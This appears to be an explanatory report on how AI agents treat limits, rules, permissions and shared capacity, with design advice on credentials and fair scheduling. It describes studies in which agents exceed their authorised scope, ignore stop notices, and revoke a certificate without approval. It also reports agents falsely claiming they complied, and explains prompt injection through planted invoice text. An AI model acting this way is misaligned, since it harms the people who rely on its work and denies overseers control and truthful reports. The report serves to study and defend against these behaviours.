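Services that enforce a limit often announce it too. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to separate the effect of knowing a limit from the effect of being unable to exceed it. To learn whether agents hold back by choice, researchers need a limit that agents can break.

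### Notices from a server

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tests limits that nothing enforces and proposes a standard notice, the Recuse Signal, that a server can show to any program that connects. Operators can use different versions to ask AI agents to withdraw, slow down, take care, or stop a task they have already begun. The notice doesn't block anything, so an agent with a valid credential can carry on. Servers usually can't block agents without also blocking people, because an agent looks the same as the person whose credential it uses.

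In the first experiment, agents had to log in to a server and check its free disk space. When a notice asked agents to withdraw, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all five of their runs, and Claude Code in both of its runs. Without the notice, the two OpenAI models always finished the task. But when the prompt said the server's owner had authorised the check, GPT-4o went ahead in four of five runs, while the other two agents still withdrew every time. Going ahead is reasonable if the owner has given permission, but a false claim of permission in the prompt could also lead an agent to go ahead.

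A larger experiment gave five models 20 runs with each notice. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always withdrew when asked to. GPT-4o withdrew in 75% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 55%. The fifth model, Llama-3.3-70B, registered the notice in only three runs and never withdrew, apparently because it struggled with the task itself.

The agents did distinguish between the notices, and never withdrew in the 176 runs in which they saw one of the milder versions. But the request to slow down had no measurable effect, and no agent mentioned pacing itself. The task was a poor test of this because it needed so few commands. Gemini used a single command in 19 of 20 runs with the notice and in 19 of 20 without it. The request to take care also had no visible effect. No agent passed the warning on to its operator in any of 100 runs, although Llama had not registered it in 12 of them.

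Stopping an agent in the middle of a task was harder. Munirathinam had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini run a server health check that takes several commands, and sent a stop notice after the first or second. Neither model stopped in any of 40 runs. They typically ran two or three more commands, which was about all that remained of the task. Every agent acknowledged the notice when it came as a message in the conversation, but finished the task anyway. None mentioned it when it appeared in the output of a command.

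In the same test, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs when the notice was in the command output, while GPT-4o-mini again never stopped.

Agents are sometimes right to ignore text in a command's output. Attackers plant instructions in material that agents read, a method known as prompt injection, and a model that obeyed every such instruction would be easy to hijack. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra resists prompt injection much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The same resistance could make newer models less responsive to genuine server notices, unless developers train them to distinguish those notices from injected instructions.

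The last experiment replaced the request with an enforced stop. The software around the model checked every tool result and ended the agent's loop as soon as it found the stop notice. This worked in all 120 runs across six models, and it never stopped an agent by mistake in 60 runs without a notice. When agents could choose whether to stop, they did so in 28 of 120 runs, 20 of them with Gemini. The perfect score is unsurprising, since the model never gets another turn. But only whoever runs the agent can install this software, so the owner of a shared server would have to stop a stranger's agent by withdrawing its credential or cutting the connection.

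Munirathinam is the study's only author. The samples are small, so Gemini's true stopping rate in the mid-task test could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Most of the models are old by late 2026. The study is good evidence that models differ in how they treat a request, but not good evidence of how current models would respond.

### Crawlers and robots.txt

The web has used a similar notice since 1994. A website can publish a text file called robots.txt that lists which programs may fetch which pages. The file can also include a crawl-delay, the minimum number of seconds a program should wait between requests. The formal standard, published in 2022, relies on whoever runs the program to comply voluntarily.

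Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, measured how bots responded to three versions of a robots.txt file. One set a 30-second delay between requests, another restricted which pages bots could fetch, and the last barred most bots entirely. A bot that visits once an hour meets a 30-second delay without reading the file, so the team also measured how often bots waited that long between requests before the delay was introduced. Bots were more likely to comply with the delay than with the other two restrictions. A site may therefore have more success requesting a delay than restricting access.

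Findings on AI crawlers are mixed. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) cites one study that found moderate compliance with robots.txt among AI bots and another that found the major AI crawlers generally respect it. Some apparent violations came from programs using another crawler's name, so a site's records can make a compliant crawler appear to break the rules.

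There is less evidence about agents that fetch pages for a user. Munirathinam cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of deployed agents, in which only 6 of 30 agents had a public statement that their crawlers respect robots.txt. The other 24 may also respect it, but site owners have no public commitment from them to rely on.

The underlying dispute is whether such an agent is a crawler or stands in for its user. One view is that a site that accepts the person should accept the agent, because people don't consult robots.txt before they open a page, and an agent that reads one article for someone does much the same job as a browser. The opposing view is that an agent can open pages far faster than a person can, and the server has to answer every request, whoever asked for it. If a user's request were enough for an exemption, most bulk jobs would qualify, since somebody usually asked for them.

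The load on a server depends more on the number and speed of requests than on how the visitor is labelled. A 30-second crawl-delay doesn't slow an agent that reads one page, but an agent comparing 40 hotels on the same site would need almost 20 minutes. Its user might find that unacceptable, though the delay would protect a small server. Whether a company may train a model on the pages is a separate question, and a site may reasonably treat visits to collect training data differently from visits on a user's behalf.

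*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 9.5% of websites barred CCBot, which collects a public dataset widely used for AI training. Fewer barred the programs that fetch pages for users of OpenAI's products (6.5%) and Anthropic's (6.1%).

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asks people who run scrapers to follow robots.txt where possible, including any crawl rate it sets. It also asks them to include their identity, the scraper's purpose and contact details in each request, so that a site's owner can ask for slower traffic. But EFF says that waiting for bots to improve may be unrealistic, and recommends that site owners also use technical measures such as caching and rate limits.

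### Rules that stand in the way of a task

Several 2026 tests examine what agents do when they can't finish a task without breaking a rule. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) uses 97 scenarios in simulated workplaces. A task might require the agent to free up computing capacity that another team's job is using, or to make a payment that still lacks a signature. The user is away and nobody can approve an exception, so the only acceptable outcome is to do part of the work, stop and report the problem.

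The team tested 12 models that their developers have published for others to run. It put the same rule either in the user's instructions or in an internal document that the task referred to. In some runs, it also told the agent to see the task through and sent up to six automatic reminders to continue. The table shows the average share of runs in which agents broke the rule.

| Where the rule was | No pressure to continue | Pressure to continue |
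|---|---|---|
| User's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

When the rule was in a document and the models were under pressure to continue, they broke it in anywhere from 1.0% of runs (GLM 5.3) to 89.7% (gpt-oss-120b). Without pressure, six of the models broke document rules in 50–66% of runs, and the other six did so in 6.2% or fewer.

The agents had usually read the rule before they broke it. Under pressure, 98.3% of violations of rules stated in documents came after the rule had appeared in the agent's tool results. Another model reviewed a sample of 98 violations and found that in 87 of them the agent had written the rule down first. These agents put the task above a rule they knew, the third cause listed in the opening section. An organisation that records its agents' quotas only on an internal wiki page should expect weaker compliance than one that includes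 them in each agent's instructions.

In one run, the user told Muse Glimmer 30B, a model from Meta, not to revoke a security certificate without a particular manager's approval. After four reminders to continue, the agent revoked it without that approval, and all nine services that depended on the certificate failed. Uncoordinated credential rotation can cause the same kind of damage.

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 30 security-testing tasks that they could complete only by going outside the stated scope. It also ran the tasks without scope restrictions to see how many each model could complete.

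| Model | Tasks completed without restrictions | Runs that broke the stated scope |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 67.8% | 57.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.4% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 44.4% | 39.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12.2% | 24.4% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 13.3% |

The two models with the fewest violations were also the least capable, so they may have got stuck before reaching the boundary. That doesn't explain why Opus went outside the scope less than half as often as Sonnet, since Opus completed more tasks. The rates in the last column are probably somewhat too high, because a model judged many of the runs and an expert's check found that it flagged too many of them. Writing the scope as a formal document instead of a casual message made no consistent difference.

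Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested whether 12 models would follow ethical, legal and safety constraints while trying to meet a performance target. Other models again served as judges. Claude Opus 4.7 had no serious violations in 80 runs, while GPT-5.5 had them in 21.2% of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 43.8% and Grok 4.20 in 62.8%. Newer models weren't reliably better than their predecessors. The rate rose in four product families and fell in five.

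A model's violation rate also depends heavily on the test. gpt-oss-120b had a violation rate of 36.2% in Li and colleagues' scenarios. In Lee and colleagues' scenarios, without pressure to continue, its rate was 12.9% for rules from the user and 64.9% for rules in a document.

Few of these scenarios involve a quota or rate limit. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) comes closer because it separately measures how often coding agents exhaust a system's resources. Among three older models using the same agent software, GPT-5 did so in 1.0% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 1.2% and Qwen3-Coder-30B in 9.0%.

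### Ordinary tasks and missing rules

Agents in everyday use often have a permitted way to finish a task, so they should break rules less often than in tests that leave them no other route. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, found that three coding agents rarely tried to break rules, even when tempted. For example, after the approved route into a service refused a request, an old route marked "do not use" was available. The agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 steps, and a filter blocked and recorded every attempt.

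Dhuri tested whether a page of written rules would make agents more careful. Three of the five attempts came without the rules and two with them, which is too few to tell. Because of an error in the test script, Dhuri also never tested the rules without the filter at three of the four boundaries. OpenAI's Codex CLI passed 99.0% of the hidden checks on its ordinary coding work without the rules but only 67.7% with them, because it followed a rule that conflicted with the task.

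Agents still attempt forbidden actions when limits are enforced. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents under strict security settings that made seven of the tasks impossible by design. On those tasks, the agents ran into a block in 67.8% of trials and averaged about ten blocked actions per trial. Many of these actions may have been ordinary steps that the agent didn't know were forbidden.

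Stating a limit can still make a large difference. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which Claude Code never took unrequested actions when its prompt stated what it was authorised to do. When the researchers removed that statement, it took such actions in 17.1% of cases. The survey suggests that the agent relies on the statement rather than inferring the limits from the task.

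The stated limit also has to stay in the text the model is working from. Agents on long tasks often replace their earlier steps with a summary to save space. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes agents that broke an explicit prohibition, such as one on changing live traffic, after the summary left it out. Such omissions could also explain a little of the gap that Lee and colleagues found, because their software always kept the user's first message but could leave the document's contents out of a summary.

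### What developers ask for and report

OpenAI's guide for developers who use GPT-6.2 suggests instructions about scope and side effects, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. Under these instructions, the model should keep working on reasonable assumptions that it can reverse later, and state what it assumed. It should stop and ask if the scope changes substantially, if something blocks it, or if the user has to make a decision, and it should check before doing anything destructive or irreversible.

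These instructions would cover deleting a colleague's files or revoking a certificate. But they could easily fail to prevent heavy use of a shared service, because sending too many requests may not change the task's scope, and each request seems harmless. A developer would have to add a separate instruction about other users. The advice is also in tension with OpenAI's 2025 guide for GPT-4.1, which, according to Lee and colleagues, recommends telling agents to continue until the task is done. In their tests, such instructions increased violations.

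In OpenAI's own test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorised scope 48% of the time without extra safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra, Its Most Advanced And Aligned AI Model Yet*, 2026). But later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in simulations with some safeguards switched off, Astra acted outside its permitted scope more often than earlier OpenAI models.

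OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, saying that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The company then cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the new model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

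Jain said that GPT-6.1 also fell short in accurately telling users what it had done. The system card for GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November 2026, reports a similar weakness. According to the passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

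Other models also give inaccurate reports. AISI found that every model it had tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. Its definition of cheating includes reaching a goal by unauthorised means. In the sample of violations that Lee and colleagues reviewed, Google's Gemma 4 26B falsely reported in 12 of 20 cases that it had followed the rule. In another of their runs, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b published a status update without the required approval, and the update went to 6,412 email subscribers. In its final report, the agent described the update as a draft still awaiting approval.

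## How should permissions and credentials be designed for agents?

An agent may break a rule it knows and then report that it complied. When the service enforces permissions, it refuses forbidden requests whether or not the agent cooperates. But it can refuse only what the agent's credential doesn't allow. An agent that services cannot distinguish from its user can do whatever the user can. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, reports that agents often act this way.

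### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A program with few privileges can do little damage when something goes wrong. If a privilege is misused, investigators also have fewer programs to examine, because fewer programs hold that privilege.

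An accounts clerk might ask an agent to enter supplier invoices from a shared mailbox into the accounts system. The agent only needs to read that mailbox and create draft payments. If it signs in as the clerk, it can also delete mail, change a supplier's bank details and release money. With that access, an agent that misreads an invoice can send an incorrect payment instead of only drafting one.

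Least privilege can only be as precise as the permissions a service offers. In the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, agents with only the permissions needed to install packages could also post messages in the package store.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in its own folder, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

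The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own folder, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Hardy's solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its use. Users would pass the compiler a capability for their output file, so a user without one for the billing file could not specify it as the output. Checking file names instead would not have worked, because some users could legitimately write in the compiler's folder, which also held other sensitive files.

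The invoice agent is in a similar position because it acts with the clerk's authority but reads text written by suppliers. An invoice might include an instruction to replace the supplier's bank details. If the agent follows it, the accounts system receives a valid request made with the clerk's authority. The agent is also easier to confuse than the compiler was, because a language model receives its user's instructions and a stranger's text in the same form. Withholding permission to change bank details is safer than relying on the model to use it only when appropriate.

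Reid and colleagues warn that an agent without a permission can ask another agent that has it to act on its behalf, and that developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind a request. Restricting the invoice agent therefore achieves little if a payments agent will do whatever the invoice agent asks.

### A token for two parties

It is better to give the invoice agent its own identity, separate from the clerk's and every other agent's, so that the firm can cut off the agent without locking out the clerk. CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from an industry coalition, distinguishes agents that run without an active user from those that act on a user's behalf. A nightly clean-up job might need only its own identity. The invoice agent acts on the clerk's behalf, so the accounts system has to identify both.

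OAuth, a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to a service, has an extension for this called token exchange. The process has four steps:

1. The clerk signs in, and the firm's authorisation server, which issues credentials, creates a token for the clerk.
2. The agent sends the server this token along with proof of its own identity.
3. The server checks whether this agent may act for the clerk. According to Oleria's *On-behalf-of identity at machine speed*, a security vendor's blog post, the clerk's token can include a list of permitted agents, and the server refuses any other.
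4. The server issues a new token for the task.

The new token might contain the following:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Accounts clerk | Whose authority the agent is using |
| Actor | Invoice agent | Who is making the request |
| Audience | Accounts system | Where the token works |
| Scope | Read invoices, create draft payments | What the token allows |
| Expiry | 10:30 | When it stops working |

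The accounts system should allow an action only if it falls within the clerk's permissions, the agent's own permissions and the token's scope. The agent then can't use the clerk's power to release payments, and it can't gain new powers by working for a manager.

If the agent passes part of the work to a second agent, the new token can record the chain from the clerk through the first agent to the second, but this record doesn't limit what the second agent can do. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing the permissions at each step, so that an agent assigned to read dates from invoices can't create payments. South considers this problem unsolved when agents delegate to further agents, because clear mechanisms for narrowing permissions are lacking.

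### Permissions that go stale

If a token expires after 30 minutes, a thief can use it for at most that long. Short lifetimes also help with sub-agents, which can keep running after someone shuts down the agent that started them. Their access ends when their tokens expire, unless they can renew the tokens on their own.

A long task can outlast its token, but the server can apply the current rules each time the token is renewed. Reid and colleagues illustrate what can happen without such a check. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, and the negotiation takes several days. Partway through, the manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's identity system. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Because the deal is with another company, the practical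 remedy is the marketplace's dispute process.

If the limit had been in a token that expired every hour, the agent would have had the correct figure within an hour of the change, but it could have overspent before then. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation removes this delay by requiring a check on every access. They were wary of systems that save time by storing the result of an earlier check, because the stored result has to be updated whenever the permission changes.

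Reid and colleagues suggest that the purchasing agent seek confirmation before closing the deal. This works only if the agent does so. A firmer method is to send every order through a gateway, which South describes as a component that intercepts requests and has a separate policy service decide whether to allow them. The gateway would compare the final price with the current limit just before sending the order, so it would block a $15,000 order even if the agent still had the old limit. The marketplace could also add a cooling-off period to give the manager time to catch an error that passed the check.

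### Approval for irreversible steps

Actions that are hard to undo need a person's approval even when the agent has permission to take them. Examples include releasing a payment, deleting the only copy of a file and revoking a credential that other programs use. Saltzer and Schroeder call the underlying idea separation of privilege. When an action requires two keys held by different people or programs, no single accident or breach of trust is enough to cause harm.

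The person may be away when the agent needs approval. South describes an existing standard, Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, that sends the request to the person's device. The request can describe the action, and the agent can continue with other work while it waits.

For a payment, this description should give the recipient, account number and amount. The accounts system should take these details from the pending payment, since the agent's summary may be wrong. The approval should apply only to that payment. Otherwise the agent could get approval for $500 and then change the amount.

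### Three agents and one key

A shared key can cause an outage even when every agent acts within its permissions. Suppose a firm's billing, support and reporting agents use the same key for a customer database, and each can replace that key through the database's management page.

At 9:00, the billing agent follows an instruction to replace old keys. It creates key 2, saves it in its own settings and revokes key 1 at once. The other two agents still have key 1, so their requests fail and they retry every second. At 9:05, the support agent finds that its key is invalid and replaces it in the same way.

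| Time | Event | Billing | Support | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 9:00 | All use key 1 | Works | Works | Works |
| 9:00 | Billing creates key 2 and revokes key 1 | Works | Fails | Fails |
| 9:05 | Support creates key 3 and revokes key 2 | Fails | Works | Fails |
| 9:10 | Billing creates key 4 and revokes key 3 | Works | Fails | Fails |

From 9:00 on, two of the three agents are always locked out. If each retries once a second, they send 1,200 failed requests in ten minutes. Longer waits between retries would reduce the load on the database but would not restore any agent's access. The reporting agent never replaces the key, so it stays locked out until someone gives it the current one.

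To prevent this, the firm should take the permission to replace keys away from the agents and give it to a single rotation service. An agent whose key stops working reports the problem to this service and stops retrying. To make the case harder, suppose that the reporting agent now runs only once a day, at 2:00 at night. The rotation then goes as follows:

1. At 9:00, the service creates key 2 and leaves key 1 working.
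2. It gives key 2 to all three agents. Billing switches at 9:01, and support switches at 9:20 after finishing a job. Reporting switches when it runs at 2:00.
3. Each agent makes a successful request with key 2 and confirms this to the service.
4. After the third confirmation, the service revokes key 1.

Both keys work for about 17 hours, and no request fails. The service needs each agent to confirm that it has switched to the new key. A lack of traffic on key 1 is weak evidence that every agent has switched, because the reporting agent sends nothing all day whichever key it has. The database records can't confirm the switch either, since they don't distinguish between agents that share a key. They are still worth checking for recent use of key 1, which could reveal a fourth program that nobody had listed.

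The overlap is dangerous if someone has stolen key 1, because the thief can also use it for 17 hours. Saltzer and Schroeder recognised in 1975 that letting users finish their work may expose sensitive data, while withdrawing their access immediately may severely disrupt them. After a theft, the firm should distribute the new key and revoke the old one within minutes, even if some jobs fail.

Separate keys avoid most of the problem, since an agent that replaces its own key can lock out only itself. South describes SPIFFE, a framework that can give each agent a short-lived identity and renew it automatically. SPIFFE requires control of the machines the agents run on, so it doesn't extend easily to other organisations. If an outside service accepts only one key per customer, a gateway can hold that key and add it to the agents' requests. The agents never receive the key, and only the gateway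 has to switch when the key changes.

### What is standard and what is draft

Much of this arrangement uses existing standards, but the parts written specifically for agents are mostly unfinished.

| Component | Status |
|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | Published standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) |
| OAuth 2.1, a revision of OAuth | Draft in February 2026, but already in use |
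| Agent accounts in SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across systems | Experimental draft in October 2025 |
| US government practice guide for agent identity | Planned in November 2026 |

The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, already follows the OAuth 2.1 draft for access to the program that offers the tool. South notes that this program often needs a custom arrangement to reach the service behind it, so the service may not receive the agent's identity.

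The planned guide comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed the project in February in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* and listed the standards it might use. They also asked for advice on basic matters, including how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys. The proposal covers only agents inside organisations, though later work may cover outside agents from untrusted sources.

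*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference notice, reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026). In November 2026, the project page at NIST's NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarised the comments and invited more, but the project description had not yet been published. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's new term for AI.) In a post based on the comments, NIST says that identity systems have had many of these problems for decades. Organisations can therefore fix much of this without waiting for the guide.

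The OpenID Foundation's work on agents has so far been mostly analysis. It published South's paper in October 2025 and answered a separate NIST request in March (OpenID Foundation, *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security*, 2026), but neither document is a standard.

Even finished standards do not cover every agent. Some operate a browser by reading the screen and clicking, and South warns that they bypass controls built for APIs. If the invoice agent works in the clerk's signed-in browser, the accounts system treats the agent's actions as the clerk's, and no token exchange takes place.

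### The limits of permissions

Narrow permissions can block useful work. Booth and colleagues ask how to apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. South sees a conflict between least privilege and authorising a flexible agent in advance. Reid and colleagues observe that organisations often get an agent approved by restricting it tightly, which leaves it suited mainly to narrow, procedural tasks.

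Starting with too few permissions is still better than starting with too many. As Saltzer and Schroeder point out, a mistake that denies access soon becomes obvious, while one that allows too much may go unnoticed in normal use. A missing permission also doesn't have to end the task. If the invoice agent finds that some invoices are in a second mailbox, it could request access to that mailbox for an hour. The refusal should explain how to make this request, because an agent that receives only an error may look for a way around the restriction.

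Every such request takes somebody's time, though, and people who receive too many may approve them without reading them. South expects users to face thousands of authorisation requests as agents multiply. Reid and colleagues describe how reviewers come to trust automated output too much and how repeated requests wear down their attention. They call these effects well studied but give no figures for agents' requests.

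Twenty agents that each make 15 approval requests a day produce 300, which would take one person five hours to review at a minute each. If only one request in 20 involves an irreversible step and fixed rules handle the rest, the reviewer has 15 left and can spend four minutes on each in an hour. Reid and colleagues recommend this kind of sorting, along with a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed that maximum, the firm should slow the agents down or add reviewers. They also suggest planting requests that a reviewer ought to reject. A reviewer who catches only 8 of 20 planted requests provides much less protection than the firm would assume from its approval records.

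Permissions also don't prevent overuse of what they allow. In an example from Reid and colleagues, every agent in a team is allowed to draw on a daily pool of API credit, and together they exhaust it well before the reset. The purchasing agent's limit has a similar weakness if it applies to each order separately, since three orders of $9,000 would each pass a $10,000 check but cost $27,000 in total. Preventing either outcome requires a running total across requests and a rule for dividing what is left.

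## How can quotas and schedulers divide capacity among agents?

Dividing a shared pool requires measuring how much each agent uses. The unit matters because an agent can stay far below a limit in one unit while using up the capacity measured in another.

### What to count

Suppose an agent has to write a report in a fixed format. Its draft keeps failing a formatting check, so it tries again every 30 seconds and sends 100,000 tokens of background material each time. The provider sees nothing wrong, since every request succeeds and two requests a minute is a very low rate. But in 12 hours the agent sends 144 million tokens. At $3 per million, the price that Agyemang and colleagues quote for Claude Sonnet, that costs $432 if nothing is cached.

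A limit on tokens per minute might not catch this either. The agent sends 200,000 a minute, and Anthropic allows even small customers 2 million a minute on its recent Sonnet models. Only a cap on spending would stop the loop. Each unit has a gap of this kind:

| Unit | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | Floods of small requests | A few very large requests |
| Tokens per minute | Large requests | Slow waste over hours or days |
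| Jobs running at once | Long sessions that occupy memory | Many short jobs in quick succession |
| Money per month | Slow waste | A burst that is cheap but overloads the service |

Providers therefore set limits in several units. Google limits requests, tokens and spending on its Gemini models, and a customer that exceeds any one of these limits gets an error. Mistral AI's *Usage limits* lists caps on requests per second, tokens per minute, tokens per month and monthly spending.

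A quota's unit should also reflect how much work each request causes. For example, Anthropic doesn't count cached input toward its standard limits. If 80% of a customer's input comes from the cache, a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute lets the customer send 10 million in total.

Counting jobs is useful because a limit on open requests does not count agents that are waiting for a tool, even though their sessions still take up room in the cache. If the server discards a waiting session's data, it has to recalculate it later, as in Huang and Liu's experiment. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *CONCUR* that this recalculation took 49.1% of the total time in one large run.

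One controller admits a limited number of agents and pauses the rest without discarding their progress. It raised throughput by up to 4.09 times with one model and 1.90 times with another. Both figures come from batch jobs, where it is acceptable for an agent to wait.

A fixed limit on the number of agents doesn't work well, because each agent needs more memory as its conversation grows. If a server has 100 units of memory and each agent's use grows from 2 units to 10, 50 agents fit at the start but need five times the available memory by the end. A limit of 10 agents is safe throughout but leaves 80% of the memory empty at first. The controller therefore adjusts the limit while the agents run.

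### Whom to count

If a service divides its capacity equally among keys, the easiest way for a firm to get more capacity is to get more keys. When three firms have one key each and a fourth firm has four, the fourth gets 57% of the capacity and the others get 14% each.

Web browsers once did something similar by opening several connections to the same server. Floyd (2000) warned in *Congestion Control Principles* that this could lead to a spiral of increasingly aggressive applications. Under the web standard of the time, a single user's program was supposed to keep no more than two connections to a server. Floyd considered the choice of unit for sharing capacity partly a policy question, since engineers could divide it by connection, by pair of machines or by single machine.

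Limits on agents should apply to the principal they act for. Google applies its Gemini limits to each project, so adding keys within a project doesn't raise the limit. But a per-project or per-account limit works only if the provider controls who may open new projects or accounts.

When a quota counts usage by principal, one agent can still starve others that share its account, as happened to four agents in the opening example. Setting limits at two levels solves this. In an example from Anthropic, an organisation may use up to 40,000 input tokens a minute and limits one workspace (a subdivision of its account) to 30,000. The other workspaces can then always use at least 10,000 between them, plus whatever the first leaves unused.

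Each workspace's share is protected by the caps on the other workspaces. If an organisation has a limit of 40,000 and caps each of its two workspaces at 30,000, each is guaranteed at least 10,000. If it has three workspaces capped at 20,000 each, any two can use the full 40,000 and leave the third with nothing. Anthropic allows caps that add up to more than the organisation's limit, so an administrator who has capped every workspace may still not have protected any of them.

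Bulk work can also go through a separate channel with its own limits. Anthropic's batch service, for example, accepts up to 100,000 requests in a single batch. The archive job in the opening example, with its 30,000 documents, would fit in one batch and leave the ordinary allowance to the other four agents.

### Max-min fairness

Once a service knows whose requests to count, it needs a rule for dividing its capacity when clients want more than it has. Suppose it can process 100 requests a second and three clients want 10, 30 and 80. An equal split offers each about 33. The first client needs only 10 and the second only 30, so the remaining 27 or so go to the third, which gets 60 in total.

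Under max-min fairness, no client can get more except by taking from one that has the same amount or less. Small clients get everything they ask for, and only the largest has to cut back.

Dividing capacity in proportion to demand rewards exaggeration. If the third client claims to want 800 instead of 80, a proportional split gives it 95 and leaves about 5 for the other two. Under max-min fairness, it gets 60 whether it claims 80 or 800.

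Max-min fairness depends on how accurately the service identifies its clients, because a client can get a larger share by using extra identities. If the third client appears as four clients that want 20 each, the service gives 10 to the first client and 18 to each of the other five. The third client's total rises from 60 to 72, and the second client's share falls from 30 to 18.

### Back-off

Max-min fairness requires a scheduler with access to every client's demands. A client often has no information except that a service has refused its request, and it has to decide when to try again.

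The usual answer is exponential back-off, in which the client doubles its wait after each failure and adds a random delay. HiveMind, the scheduler that Agyemang and colleagues built, waits this long before a retry:

min(*d*max, *d*base × 2^*k* + a random amount between 0 and *d*base)

Here *k* counts the retries from zero. With a base delay of one second, the waits are 1–2 seconds, then 2–3, 4–5, 8–9 and so on, up to the maximum *d*max.

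Doubling the wait reduces the load if the service stays overloaded, and the random part spreads out the clients' returns, but in this formula by at most one second. If a service refuses 100 clients at once, all 100 come back within the same second after their eight-second wait. If each client instead chose a random wait between 0 and 8 seconds, about 12 would return each second.

A server can undo the randomness by telling every client to wait the same time, such as 60 seconds. If they all obey exactly, they retry together. HiveMind adds no random delay to the server's wait time, but its retries also queue for a limited number of slots, which spreads them out. Clients without such a queue should add a random delay to the server's wait time.

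### Additive increase, multiplicative decrease

Back-off delays the retry of a failed request, but it doesn't set how fast a client sends new ones. Internet engineers had to solve this problem in the mid-1980s, when overload caused congestion collapse. Computers kept resending data that was already on its way or had arrived, so the network did less useful work as traffic grew.

Chiu and Jain (1989), in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, studied clients that know neither the system's capacity nor how many other clients share it, and receive only a signal of whether it is overloaded. The paper shows that a simple rule leads such clients towards full use of the capacity and equal shares. Each client adds the same small amount to its rate while there is no overload, and cuts its rate by the same proportion, for example by half, when there is one.

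Suppose two clients send 70 and 30 requests a second, and the service signals an overload when the total reaches 100. Both halve their rates, then increase them at the same pace until the next overload.

| Moment | Client A | Client B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First overload | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| After halving | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Second overload | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| After halving | 30 | 20 | 10 |
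| Third overload | 55 | 45 | 10 |
| After halving | 27.5 | 22.5 | 5 |
| Fourth overload | 52.5 | 47.5 | 5 |

Each time two agents halve their usage, the difference between them also halves, and equal increases leave it unchanged. Chiu and Jain instead measured fairness by ratios. Halving leaves a ratio of 70 to 30 unchanged, and the equal increases then bring it closer to one.

Other combinations don't equalize the two clients' rates. If both clients raise and lower their rates by fixed amounts, the rates stay 40 apart. A keeps sending 7 requests for every 3 of B's if they change their rates by fixed percentages instead.

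Just after clients halve their rates in response to an overload, they use only half of what the service could provide. If they cut their rates by a fifth instead, use never falls below 80% of capacity, but it takes about three overloads to halve the difference between their rates.

The analysis assumes that all clients get the same signal at the same time and obey it. Chiu and Jain left the effects of delayed signals for later work. The delay may be longer for agents than for network traffic, because a model can take many seconds to answer. Chen and colleagues adapted the rule to set how many agents may run at once, using the state of the server's cache as the signal.

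Anthropic's ramp limit resembles the additive half of the rule. It lets a customer's use of a model exceed its recent peak by only a fixed step each minute, until that use reaches the ordinary rate limit.

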